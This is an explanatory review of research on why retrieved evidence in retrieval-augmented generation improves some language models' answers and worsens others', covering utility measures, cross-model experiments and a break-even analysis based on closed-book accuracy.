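# Why the Same Supplied Evidence Helps Some Language Models and Harms Others

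## What does it mean for supplied evidence to help or harm a model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting each piece from the pieces before it. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can state from those weights alone. Everything else that shapes an answer comes from the prompt, the text that a user or a surrounding program gives the model along with the question.

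Parametric knowledge has gaps. A model cannot state facts that postdate its training, and it does badly on facts that its training text rarely mentioned. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, add that a model may fail to recall facts stored in its weights. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), named in a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues.

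In RAG, a user asks a question, and a search component called the retriever compares it with documents already split into short passages and picks the closest matches. Some retrievers score shared words, most often with a formula called BM25, while others turn the question and passages into lists of numbers and compare those. The program then puts the best matches into the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. *Preference Is Not Intervention* (Zhou, 2026) used a typical template containing the question, a numbered block of evidence, and an instruction to return only a short answer. The model's weights don't change, and nothing in the procedure forces the model to use or ignore the passages.

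People had good reasons to expect supplied evidence only to help. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, list four: fewer invented facts, updates without retraining, access to a company's own documents, and sources that a reader can check. They also describe the conventional view that trusted documents should make a model safer, unless an attacker plants bad text in the collection. These expectations assume that a model can ignore evidence that is of no use to it. *RARE* (2025) requires that a model that answers a question correctly on its own still answer it correctly whatever the search returns. Models often fail to meet this requirement, so researchers need a way to measure how far they fall short.

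### Evidence utility

The basic measure compares two runs of the same model on the same question, one with a passage and one without. For model m, question q and passage d:

U(m, q, d) = score(m, q, d) − score(m, q, no passage)

A positive U means the evidence helped the model, and a negative U means it harmed it. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) mark an answer right if it contains any accepted answer string, so U can only be +1, 0 or −1. Zhou's main experiment uses token F1, which gives partial credit. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's tokens that appear in the reference answer and the share of the reference's tokens that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "Spring Creek" and the model writes "Creek", those shares are 1 and 1/2, and F1 is 2/3.

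*MIRAGE* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 7,560 questions, asked a model what the Australian resort of Torquay would be called today if it had kept its original name. Without any passage, the model correctly answered Spring Creek. When given a passage that says the original name was Spring Creek and adds that an 1882 directory listed the place as Puebla, the model answered Puebla. The passage's utility for that model on that question is therefore −1, even though the passage contains the correct answer.

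U can also be 0 for an accurate passage. According to Zhang and colleagues, U is positive only if the model lacks the answer, the passage has relevant information, and the model can use it. When answers are scored as right or wrong, U can only be 0 or −1 on a question the model already gets right without the passage, and 0 or +1 on one it gets wrong. This is why it is important in later work to split questions by what the model knew beforehand. U also depends on the model, m. Zhou found that the same passage can help one model and harm another.

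A plain accuracy score counts "I don't know" as an error. A correct answer that turns into a decline therefore lowers the score as much as one that turns into a falsehood, though the two are very different for a patient. *LABEL* (2026), which tests models on drug knowledge, counts declines separately. For three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, supplying a page that didn't contain the answer raised declines by 26.0 points on questions about what a drug treats and by 32.9 points on questions about when it is unsafe.

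### Taking one passage out

Retrievers usually supply several passages at once, and a passage on its own is then an artificial case. The leave-one-out variant starts from the full set D and removes a single passage:

U(m, q, d) = score(m, q, D) − score(m, q, D without d)

Zhou applied it to sets of eight passages, which took ten runs per question for each model: one with no evidence, one with all eight passages, and eight with one passage missing. In *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the same quantity to filter passages, keeping only those whose removal makes the answer worse. About 80% of the passages in their training data had values near zero.

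A passage can score 0 in the leave-one-out test even if it would help the model on its own. Suppose a model cannot answer a question unaided, and passages A and B both state the answer. Each has a utility of +1 when supplied alone, but scores 0 in the leave-one-out test because the model can still get the answer from the other. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the general problem, and *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports it for duplicated sentences. Deng and colleagues remove near-duplicates before they compute anything.

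Passages that depend on each other produce the reverse disagreement. To say where a film's director was born, a model may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. Each passage scores 0 alone and +1 in the leave-one-out test.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids the false zeros by averaging a passage's contribution over every possible subset of the others. But an exact calculation takes a lot of computation, since even eight passages have 256 subsets. The Shapley value also gives each passage 1/2 in both of the examples above, so it doesn't distinguish a redundant copy from a passage that holds half of the necessary evidence.

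Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that removing a passage changes little if the model learned the same fact in training. A near-zero attribution score may therefore mean that the passage is irrelevant, or that it is correct but the model did not need it.

Redundancy can hide harm as well as help. If two documents repeat the same error, deleting either one leaves the error in place, so a leave-one-out audit would flag neither. The single-passage measure would detect both, but it would miss a passage that misleads only in combination with others. Anyone checking a document collection for harm therefore has reason to use both methods.

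### One passage, one question, one test set

Evidence can do harm at the level of a passage, a question or a whole test set, and published results often report only the last. A passage is harmful when its utility is negative. For a question, the evidence is harmful when the whole supplied set turns a right answer into a wrong one. A set can include a misleading passage and still leave the answer right, because a better passage outweighs it. For a test set, the evidence is harmful when average accuracy is lower with it than without it.

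The invented results below show how much an average can conceal.

| Question | Model A, no evidence | Model A, with evidence | Model B, no evidence | Model B, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
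| 7 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Total right** | **4** | **6** | **4** | **6** |

Both models go from 40% to 60% accuracy. The average gain is the number of correct answers gained minus the number lost, divided by the number of questions, which is (2 − 0)/10 for model A and (5 − 3)/10 for model B. The gains are equal even though model B lost three of the four answers it had right.

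Cao and colleagues measure harm question by question with a no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the score with retrieval is at least as high as the score without. Model A gets 100% and model B gets 70%. They acknowledge that a model that is always wrong would get a perfect rate, and row 10 counts in model B's favour for the same reason. Dividing the lost answers by the answers that were right without retrieval (three out of four for model B) gives a harsher measure that is more informative for judging harm.

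Supplied evidence has greatly improved accuracy on one test set and reduced it on another. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) tested ten models on questions about Mexican regulation. With the evidence, gpt-oss-120b went from 16 right answers out of 98 to 95, gaining 79 and losing none. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that its model was about six points more accurate with no documents than with ordinary retrieved ones. With the retrieved documents, the model missed eight questions that it had answered correctly without them. One question was which team Colin Kaepernick played for, and the model's answer changed from "San Francisco 49ers" to "Not enough information".

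The choice of test questions limits how much harm researchers can find. Park and colleagues dropped questions that a small Llama model could answer without help. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran five models on 1,000 of the remaining questions, closed-book accuracy was between 3.6% and 9.6%, so supplied evidence could turn a right answer wrong on at most about one question in ten. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) uses only questions that the model has already answered wrongly. This suits a study of correction, but it leaves no right answers for the evidence to turn wrong. A large average gain on test sets like these is therefore good evidence that supplied evidence helps, but gives almost no reason to think it is harmless.

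### The four comparison conditions

Researchers vary what goes into the prompt to find out why a score changes. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compare four conditions. The table below shows them for the Torquay question, with invented passages in the last two rows.

| Condition | Text in the prompt | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | What the model can state from its weights; the baseline for the rest |
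| Oracle evidence | The passage with the name Spring Creek | Whether the model can use the right text, with search errors ruled out |
| On-topic text without the answer | A passage on Torquay's beaches | The effect of related material that cannot settle the question |
| Random text | A passage on arboretums | The effect of extra text as such |

A sound baseline is hard to set because the instructions often change along with the evidence. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), the prompt with a passage tells the model to use only that passage, while the closed-book prompt tells it to use prior knowledge and its best judgment. The difference between the two scores therefore combines the effects of the passage and the instruction. The instruction's effect can be large. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* found that, with no evidence in either run, two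 of ten models scored 10.7 and 12.5 points higher when the prompt required an answer than when it allowed them to abstain. In *In RAG We Trust?*, the prompt instructed the model to answer only from the supplied text. Given irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, which shows that it was following the instruction more than that it was confused. Zhou's comparison is cleaner because it keeps the prompt the same and replaces the documents with a note that no evidence was provided.

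Studies that compare two kinds of document also need the closed-book baseline. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that name only the broader family of the answer with pages that don't mention it. Before any adjustment for the baseline, the model Qwen2.5-7B gave wrong answers 15.6 points more often with the family pages. But the two kinds of page went with different questions, and closed-book results on those questions already differed, so *CLADE* subtracts the closed-book outcomes before attributing any effect to the pages.

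Length also has to be held constant, because ten passages differ from one in quantity as well as content. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, keep twenty passages in the prompt throughout and swap most of the close competitors for passages that rank far lower in the search, so length cannot explain any change after the swap. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* pads its answer-free evidence to within 10% of the word count of the complete evidence. It also acknowledges a limitation of most of these designs. Researchers usually check for the answer by searching for its exact wording, but a model may still be able to infer the answer from a text without that wording.

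Of the four conditions, random text has the most disputed results. *The Power of Noise* (2024) added random documents to a passage containing the answer and reported that accuracy did not fall, and sometimes rose. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect under the original settings, which cut answers off after 15 tokens (word pieces). The effect weakened or disappeared when they relaxed the prompt and the length limit. Until someone tries other prompts, a result from any of the four conditions is established only for the prompt that was tested.

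Researchers attribute the harm in these comparisons to three main causes. A knowledge conflict occurs when the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge point to different answers. Over-deference occurs when the model gives up a correct answer because a supplied text states or implies something else. Distraction occurs when added text lowers accuracy without contradicting the right answer, so the Torquay error is strictly a case of distraction.

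## How often do models disagree about the same passage?

The most direct test is Zhou's August 2026 experiment. Nine models answered the same 100 questions using the same eight passages for each question, the same prompt and the same scoring rule, so only the model varied. Half of the questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of searches people typed into Google. The other half came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Every set of passages contained supporting evidence. Five of the models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna, ran on their providers' servers. The other four, compressed versions of smaller models (8 to 9 billion parameters), ran on one consumer graphics card.

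Zhou measured each passage's leave-one-out utility in F1. Nine models form 36 pairs, and comparing each pair on 800 passages gives 28,800 comparisons. Zhou's counts break down as follows.

| Effect of the passage on the two models | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It moves neither score | 17,246 | 59.9% |
| It moves one score only | 8,348 | 29.0% |
| It moves both in the same direction | 2,139 | 7.4% |
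| It helps one model and harms the other | 1,067 | 3.7% |

From these counts, Zhou reports that when a passage affected at least one model of a pair, it affected only one of them 72.3% of the time. When it affected both, it helped one and harmed the other 33.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 28.3% to 37.7%). These reversals make up less than 4% of all comparisons, and passages that affected only one model were about eight times as common.

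The 33.3% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often passages help. If passages were equally likely to help or harm, two models reacting independently would disagree half the time. If four out of five effects were positive, they would disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The models do agree well beyond chance about which passages matter. A passage affected both models in 3,206 comparisons, whereas Zhou's per-model rates imply about 1,900 if each model had reacted independently.

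Any change in F1 counts as movement here, so a passage that makes a model add one word to a correct answer counts as harmful. The counts of affected passages therefore include some trivial effects. The average gains are easier to read:

| Model | Share of passages that moved its score | Average gain from the eight passages (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.8% | +0.386 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 13.4% | +0.336 |
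| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21.0% | +0.272 |
| Llama-3.3-8B | 34.0% | +0.220 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | +0.215 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 32.8% | +0.185 |
| K3 | 30.1% | +0.184 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.0% | +0.178 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.0% | +0.169 |

The evidence raised F1 for all nine models. F1 runs from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.169 is equivalent to turning about 17 of every 100 answers from completely wrong to completely right and leaving the rest unchanged. The two models that reacted to the fewest passages gained the most. A likely reason is that a model that reliably finds the answer in the set still finds it when another passage is removed, whereas a less steady model changes its answer whenever the prompt changes. If so, reacting to many passages is partly a sign of fragility.

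Some of the disagreement between models could also be noise, because a model's results can change from one run to the next. Zhou accidentally ran Qwen3.5-9B through the whole experiment twice, which provides a partial check. In 122 cases, a passage had an effect in at least one run. The effect appeared in only one run in 13 of these cases and in both runs in the other 109. It changed direction in two of those 109, or 1.8%, compared with 33.3% between different models. If the other models are as steady as this one, noise cannot explain most of the reversals, but some of the models are probably less steady. When Zhou repeated runs on two other test sets, the share of affected cases that changed direction ranged from zero to 66%, depending on the model and the test set. K3 and GPT-5.6-Luna were the least steady. Nobody has repeated the main experiment for the other eight models.

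### How much of the variation comes from the model?

A variance decomposition splits each of the 7,200 utilities into parts and asks how much each part varies. For model m, question q and a passage at position p in the search ranking:

U(m, q, p) = average + model + question + position + model × question + model × position + question × position + remainder

The "model" part, which statisticians call a main effect, is the amount by which a model's utilities are higher or lower than other models' across the whole experiment. "Model × question" is an interaction. It captures a model reacting unusually strongly or weakly to the evidence on one question, beyond what its own average and the question's average would predict. Zhou found these shares:

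| Part | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.4% |
| Question | 6.0% |
| Position | 2.3% |
| Model × question | 29.8% |
| Model × position | 0.8% |
| Question × position | 23.7% |
| Remainder | 37.1% |

The model's main effect is tiny, so no model gets much more out of individual passages than the others overall. Which models benefit more varies from question to question. Some of the variation in the model × question row would appear even in random data. Zhou estimated how much by shuffling the values among the nine models 10,000 times, which gave a median of 8.4%. The observed 29.8% is far higher, so results from testing a method of supplying evidence on a single model may not hold for others.

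Zhou observed each combination of model, question and passage only once, so the remaining 37.1% mixes real three-way effects with noise that can't be separated from them. The rows that involve the model add up to 68%, but Zhou points out that this total includes the noise.

Unfortunately, the remainder also includes any disagreement about individual passages. The model × question row is the cleanest number in the decomposition, but it averages over the eight passages, so it measures whether models react differently to a question's evidence as a whole rather than to each passage.

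The leave-one-out method probably inflates that number too. All eight of a model's utilities on a question are calculated from the same full-set score. If the model happens to score low on that one prompt, all eight utilities fall together, and this counts as a model × question effect in the decomposition. The shuffling moves each passage's values separately, which breaks up these joint changes, so the 8.4% doesn't account for them. Some of the gap between 8.4% and 29.8% may come from one odd answer per question. Running the full-set prompt several times for each model would show how much.

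### Do the differences carry over to other questions?

If differences between models persisted, a developer could test a model once, record what kind of evidence suits it, and reuse that profile. Zhou checked for persistence with a split-half test, which divides the questions randomly into two halves. Zhou measured how differently each pair of models ranked the same passages by usefulness on each half, then correlated the two lists of distances. A correlation near 1 means that pairs that rank passages alike on one half also do so on the other, while a correlation near 0 means that the resemblance does not carry over. Zhou took the median correlation over 1,000 random splits.

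A second version of the test uses only the passages that affect both models, and measures how often a passage helps one and harms the other.

Passages can rank in the same order for two models even when the models differ on which passages help. Suppose three passages have utilities of +0.5, +0.2 and +0.1 for one model and +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 for another. The ranking is the same, but the last two passages help the first model and harm the second. The ranking is enough for a search system that always supplies the best three passages, but a system that decides whether to supply a passage at all needs to account for whether it helps or harms the model.

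Zhou ran the test on the main experiment and on three other collections. RAMDocs has open-ended questions with correct, misleading and irrelevant documents. RAGuard has real-world claims to label true or false, with documents from Reddit. For both, Zhou used thirteen models and the single-passage measure of utility. The third collection, PRISM, comes from *Rank4Gen* (Fan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) and records which ordered sets of documents led each of seven models to good answers. PRISM has no measure of harm, so only the ranking test applies.

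| Collection | Task | Stability of ranking | Stability of direction | Highest direction score to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Open questions | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| PRISM | Open questions | 0.79 | not measured | not measured |
| RAMDocs | Open questions | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| RAGuard | True or false | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The last column gives the median score from Zhou's simulation, in which each pair of models has a fixed rate of disagreement about whether a passage helps or harms. The column is needed because few passages affect both models in a pair, and sparse data lower the correlation even when those rates are stable.

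Rankings remained similar in all four collections. In PRISM, the similarity depended much more on which documents a model did well with than on their order. Shuffling each preferred set lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.70, while replacing the documents with random ones lowered it to 0.31.

The direction results are less clear than the contrast between 0.14 and 0.75 suggests. In the main experiment, the direction score is well below what the simulation predicts. On RAMDocs, the score of 0.35 is only slightly below the simulated 0.38, and Zhou acknowledges that noise between runs could explain the difference. The evidence that direction is less stable than sparse data alone would explain therefore comes mainly from the main experiment's 100 questions. Even with 200 questions, the simulation, which assumes fixed disagreement rates, would score only about 0.55.

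On RAMDocs, the stability of direction was 0.33 for correct documents, but only 0.10 for misleading ones and 0.09 for irrelevant ones. Misleading documents scored much higher on RAGuard, at 0.71. If two models resist the same false documents on one set of open questions, a developer has little reason to expect the same on the next set, which makes harm harder to predict.

Zhou suspected that the answer format was responsible, because a true-or-false verdict gives a model fewer ways to respond to a conflict. Zhou tested this by rerunning RAMDocs with two options per question, the right answer and the false one. Overall stability of direction rose from 0.35 to 0.48, but the interval around the change includes zero. For misleading documents it rose from 0.10 to 0.59, though Zhou could measure this only where the right answer was option A. Where the false answer was option A, nearly every model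 switched to it after reading the misleading document, which left no differences between pairs to correlate. The explanation is plausible, and Zhou calls the evidence suggestive.

### Can one model use passages chosen for another?

If two models need different evidence, each should do worse with the other's passages. Zhou tested this on 50 of the questions. Each model's selection contained the passages that had helped it, plus padding when there were too few. Each of the nine models then answered from all nine selections, for a total of 4,050 trials. Regret is a model's F1 with its own selection minus its F1 with another model's.

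Models scored 0.031 F1 higher with their own selections than, on average, with other models' selections, a difference of about three answers in a hundred. Zhou found no evidence that a model loses less when it borrows from a model with similar utilities. Regret should have risen with the distance between two models, but the correlation was −0.27 and not statistically significant. The pattern of regret on one half of the questions also did not reappear on the other half.

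Zhou concludes that similarity between models is not a sound basis for transferring decisions about evidence. The experiment supports caution, but it shows most clearly that borrowing another model's selection of passages did little harm, which left very little regret to predict. An average selection contained 1.08 passages that had helped and 2.77 that were padding. For a given question, 47.7% of pairs of models had selected exactly the same passages. The average size of the regret was 0.035, about the same as its standard error. K3 and Ministral-8B even did slightly better with the selection borrowed from the most similar model than with their own.

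Zhang and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion, that useful passages do not transfer between models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on six question sets. They counted a candidate passage as useful to a model if its utility when supplied alone was +1, then gave each model all of its useful passages together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions.

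| Model | No passages | Top 20 search results | Passages chosen by people | The model's own useful passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2 | 58.1 | 70.5 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7 | 58.4 | 67.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.4 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.5 | 64.1 | 73.6 | 82.2 |

The same search results raised Llama's score by 22 points and Qwen3-8B's by 34, but the two models finished with almost the same score. Most of the difference in gain comes from Llama's higher score without the search results.

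Each model did best with its own useful passages, usually followed by passages chosen by people and then by another model's useful passages. Passages from the same family of models worked better than passages from the other family. Only about half of the passages chosen by people counted as useful for a given model, and the rest tended to be harder for the model to predict. But Zhang and colleagues judged that about 90% of a model's useful passages would be useful to anyone asking the question, which suggests that most of them are not useful only to that model.

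### The problem with selecting and testing on the same questions

Both results have the same weakness. Zhou, like Zhang and colleagues, chose passages by their measured effect on a model's answers to certain questions, then tested the same model on the same questions. This almost guarantees an advantage for a model's own selection, because passages that failed to help that model have already been removed (apart from Zhou's padding). The selection also uses the correct answers, which no working search system has. Zhou therefore labels the 0.031 advantage as in-sample.

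The definition of a useful passage in Zhang and colleagues' experiment makes the problem worse, because no passage can score +1 on a question that the model already answers correctly. That model's set of useful passages for the question is therefore empty, and another model that is given the set has to answer from memory.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B answers 75.5% correctly without passages and Qwen3-8B answers 59.2%. Llama therefore answers at least 16.3% of the questions correctly that Qwen gets wrong. Llama has no useful passages for these questions because it doesn't need any, so Qwen still gets them wrong when it borrows Llama's useful passages, and its accuracy cannot exceed 83.7%. Qwen scored 88.0% with passages chosen by people, which don't depend on Llama's answers, and 95.8% with its own useful passages. For this pair, the order that Zhang and colleagues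 report (own passages first, then people's, then another model's) follows from the definition of a useful passage, without testing Qwen on Llama's passages.

The result is still meaningful, because models do know different things. But the exchange cannot show that two models need different passages when both lack the answer. It also cannot show that a passage that helps one model harms another, because the definition groups harmful passages with neutral ones. Repeating the exchange on only the questions that both models get wrong unaided would be a simple way to test whether any difference remains once knowledge is equal.

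A realistic system has to choose passages without knowing the right answer. The same group studied this problem earlier in *Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024), where they asked five models to pick out passages that were useful rather than merely relevant. For example, a passage describing leaves turning red in autumn is relevant to the question of why leaves change colour, but doesn't help answer it. That paper assumed that a passage is equally useful to every model. The newer benchmark, SpecUBench, instead has each model pick the passages that would be useful to itself, with instructions to count only information that is new to it.

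The models are poor at this. On Natural Questions, when none of the passages could improve a model's answer, the model correctly rejected all of them less than 10% of the time under every method that Zhang and colleagues tried. The earlier pattern disappeared when the models exchanged these realistic selections, which worked well across models. Llama-3.1-8B even answered better with passages picked by Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B than with its own. So in practice, a stronger model's better judgment outweighed any needs particular to Llama. This also fits the objection above, since a model's own passages lose their advantage once the selection no longer uses the model's test results.

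### Tests on new questions

Passages belong to particular questions, so researchers cannot choose them using one set of questions and test them on another. They can instead train a program to choose passages, then test it on questions it has not seen. Such a program is called a reranker because it reorders search results.

*Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a reranker by rewarding it when Qwen2.5-7B answered well from the passages it selected. On HotpotQA questions outside the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's F1 rose from 41.2 to 43.2 out of 100. Without further training, the reranker also improved the answers of smaller and larger Qwen models, Llama-3.1, GLM-4, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-4o. A reranker trained on feedback from one model would not help so many others if the usefulness of evidence depended mostly on the individual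 model.

Fan and colleagues took the opposite approach and told their reranker which model would read the passages. In their controlled comparisons, sets of documents that worked well for one model could work badly for another. Their reranker improved F1 for most of the models they tested, but only modestly, by at most 2.08 points over the best competing method that selects sets of passages. Part of that gain may come from features of the reranker unrelated to the model's identity. Models in the PRISM data also differed most in how often they answered well at all, and the choice and order of documents mattered less. Some of the apparent differences in which evidence suits each model are therefore probably differences in overall ability.

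*Beyond Relevance* (2026) describes a trade-off between general and model-specific measures of usefulness. A general measure carries over better between models, but a measure tailored to one model may give better results for that model. Evidence from new questions suggests that the part of usefulness shared across models is larger than the part specific to one model.

The harm a passage does also seems to be largely shared across models. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models irrelevant passages and told them to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. They scored each passage by the probability that the model would answer anyway. The scores correlated strongly across models, and Amiraz and colleagues argue that how distracting a passage is depends mainly on the passage and little on the model. Adding a highly distracting passage to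 one with the right answer lowered the accuracy of all seven models, by 5.9 to 11.5 points. But they classified passages as highly distracting for each model separately, so these losses do not all come from the same passages.

A correlation of this kind also measures agreement about ranking, and as in Zhou's experiment, models can rank passages alike even when the same passage affects them very differently. One test question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, and a generated passage calls it a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The probability of answering from this passage was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage highly distracting if this probability is above 0.8. A filter with that cutoff would remove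 the passage for the three smallest models and keep it for the other four.

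## Why can evidence help a model that lacks the answer and harm one that has it?

Evidence can only correct wrong answers or spoil right ones, so its average effect depends on how many answers the model already had right. Two models can therefore react to evidence in the same way, yet one improves and the other gets worse.

### The break-even point

Let k be the share of questions that a model answers correctly with no evidence. Let g be the share of the remaining questions that evidence fixes, and h the share of the right answers that it breaks. With evidence, the model keeps k(1 − h) of its right answers and gains (1 − k)g new ones. Subtracting the starting score k gives:

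net change = (1 − k)g − kh

As k rises, the model has fewer wrong answers that evidence could correct and more right answers that it could spoil. The expected gains and losses are equal when k = g/(g + h), and above that point evidence lowers average accuracy.

Suppose evidence corrects 30% of the answers a model would otherwise get wrong (g = 0.30) and spoils 10% of those it would otherwise get right (h = 0.10). A model that gets 40% right without evidence (k = 0.4) gains 18 percentage points (0.6 × 0.30) and loses 4 (0.4 × 0.10), so its accuracy rises by 14 points. A model with k = 0.9 gains 3 points and loses 9, so its accuracy falls by 6. Gains and losses cancel out at k = 0.75.

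Evidence helps on average only if g/h is greater than k/(1 − k). A model that already gets half the questions right benefits if evidence fixes its wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks its right ones. At k = 0.9, the first rate has to be more than nine times the second. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* answered 83.7% of its questions correctly without documents, so it needed a ratio of about five, which ordinary retrieval did not reach.

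The value of k depends on the questions as much as on the model. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), the closed-book accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 31.2% to 92.8% across question sets. With the invented values of g and h above, evidence would raise the model's accuracy by about 17 points on the set with the lowest closed-book accuracy and lower it by about 7 points on the set with the highest.

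A case similar to the invented one has appeared in real data. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different Zhou from the nine-model experiment) gave two compressed 8-billion-parameter models the same 500 trivia questions. Each model answered once without documents, then with one passage that supported the right answer and three unrelated ones. The values below follow from their published rates and counts, averaged over two instructions and three positions of the supporting passage.

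| Model | k | g | h | Break-even k | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 71% | 14% | 83% | +14 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 73% | 12% | 86% | +29 points |

Qwen gained twice as much as Llama, although the two had nearly the same g and h. If Qwen had had Llama's k, it would have gained about 16 points. The questions came from a pool chosen earlier with a Llama model, which may have inflated Llama's k. A spread in average gains, like the one from +0.169 to +0.386 in the nine-model experiment, therefore doesn't prove that the models use evidence differently.

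### A study in which retrieval made small models worse

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured all three quantities directly. The study tested five models, from 360 million to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. The document collection was a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, split into 500,000 passages. In one condition, the models received ordinary search results. In the oracle condition, the first passage contained the wording of the answer. Pandey found such a passage for 756 questions and based the main results on those.

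A model counted as knowing an answer if its closed-book answer matched the reference exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. The smallest model knew only 11 answers, too few to measure h, and the test of the 8-billion-parameter model was shorter and had no oracle condition. The other three models are versions of Qwen2.5. The break-even points, and the oracle results for the two smaller models, are calculated here from Pandey's rates.

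| Model | k | Evidence | g | h | Break-even k | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9.0% | ordinary | 4.6% | 64.0% | 6.7% | −1.6 points |
| 1.5B | 9.0% | oracle | 10.0% | 57.0% | 14.9% | +4.0 points |
| 3B | 13.6% | ordinary | 6.2% | 53.6% | 10.4% | −1.9 points |
| 3B | 13.6% | oracle | 12.8% | 45.6% | 21.9% | +4.9 points |
| 7B | 18.5% | ordinary | 8.0% | 51.2% | 13.5% | −3.0 points |
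| 7B | 18.5% | oracle | 14.6% | 41.6% | 26.0% | +4.2 points |

For the 7B model, ordinary retrieval gained 6.5 points on unknown questions and lost 9.5 on known ones, a net change of −3.0 points. Based on Pandey's confidence intervals for g and h, the margin on that net change is roughly two points either way. Oracle evidence made the net change positive because it raised the break-even point from below the model's k to above it.

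Pandey concludes that the bottleneck for models of this size is using what they retrieve, and that better search would not help much. That conclusion rests on the finding that a 7B model gives the right answer only 14.6% of the time when the supplied text contains it. If that figure is right, retrieval is close to useless for small models.

### Why is the oracle figure so low?

Other 2026 work contradicts Pandey's finding. Given oracle text, the same Qwen model reached 82.4% in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, and the two 8-billion-parameter models above corrected more than 70% of their failures. Pandey's study differs from these in several ways that might explain the disagreement.

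Exact-match scoring explains a small part of the result, because it rejects a full sentence that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia. Pandey estimates that accepting such answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Exact matching need not reject so many correct answers. Zhou and colleagues also used it, but their closed-book and evidence prompts both asked for a short phrase or a single name, whereas the instructions Pandey quotes don't mention length.

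Compression is an unlikely explanation. Pandey stored the Qwen models' weights at 4 bits each, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality, but the two models in *RAG-Stress* were also stored at 4 bits. Pandey also tested an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions, and its score fell from 24.0% to 17.5% with ordinary retrieval. This suggests that compression didn't cause the harm from ordinary retrieval. The test had no oracle condition, so it can't show whether compression affected the oracle result.

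Pandey also tried three prompts on the 3B model, including one that allowed it to fall back on its own knowledge. The model scored 12.0%, 12.5% and 9.0% with these prompts, against 19.5% with no retrieval. These runs, too, used ordinary search results, so a better prompt might still have raised the oracle score.

The questions are not too hard. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026), three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters improved from an F1 of 0.24–0.30 on HotpotQA without evidence to 0.77–0.80 with oracle text. Pandey's 7B model answered 16.9% of its unknown HotpotQA questions from oracle text. Xia's models are about twice the size and F1 is a more lenient score, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

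The most likely cause is the choice of oracle passages. Xia used the passages that HotpotQA's annotators had marked as supporting the answer. Pandey accepted any passage that contained the answer's wording, so a passage about another Spielberg film would qualify for the question of who directed *Schindler's List*.

The coverage figures suggest that this happened often. A 2% sample of articles should include the article that answers a given question about one time in fifty, or somewhat more often if several articles state the fact, but Pandey found a match for 75.6% of the questions. Most of the matching passages probably mention the right name or date in another context. HotpotQA's questions make this worse because they draw on multiple passages.

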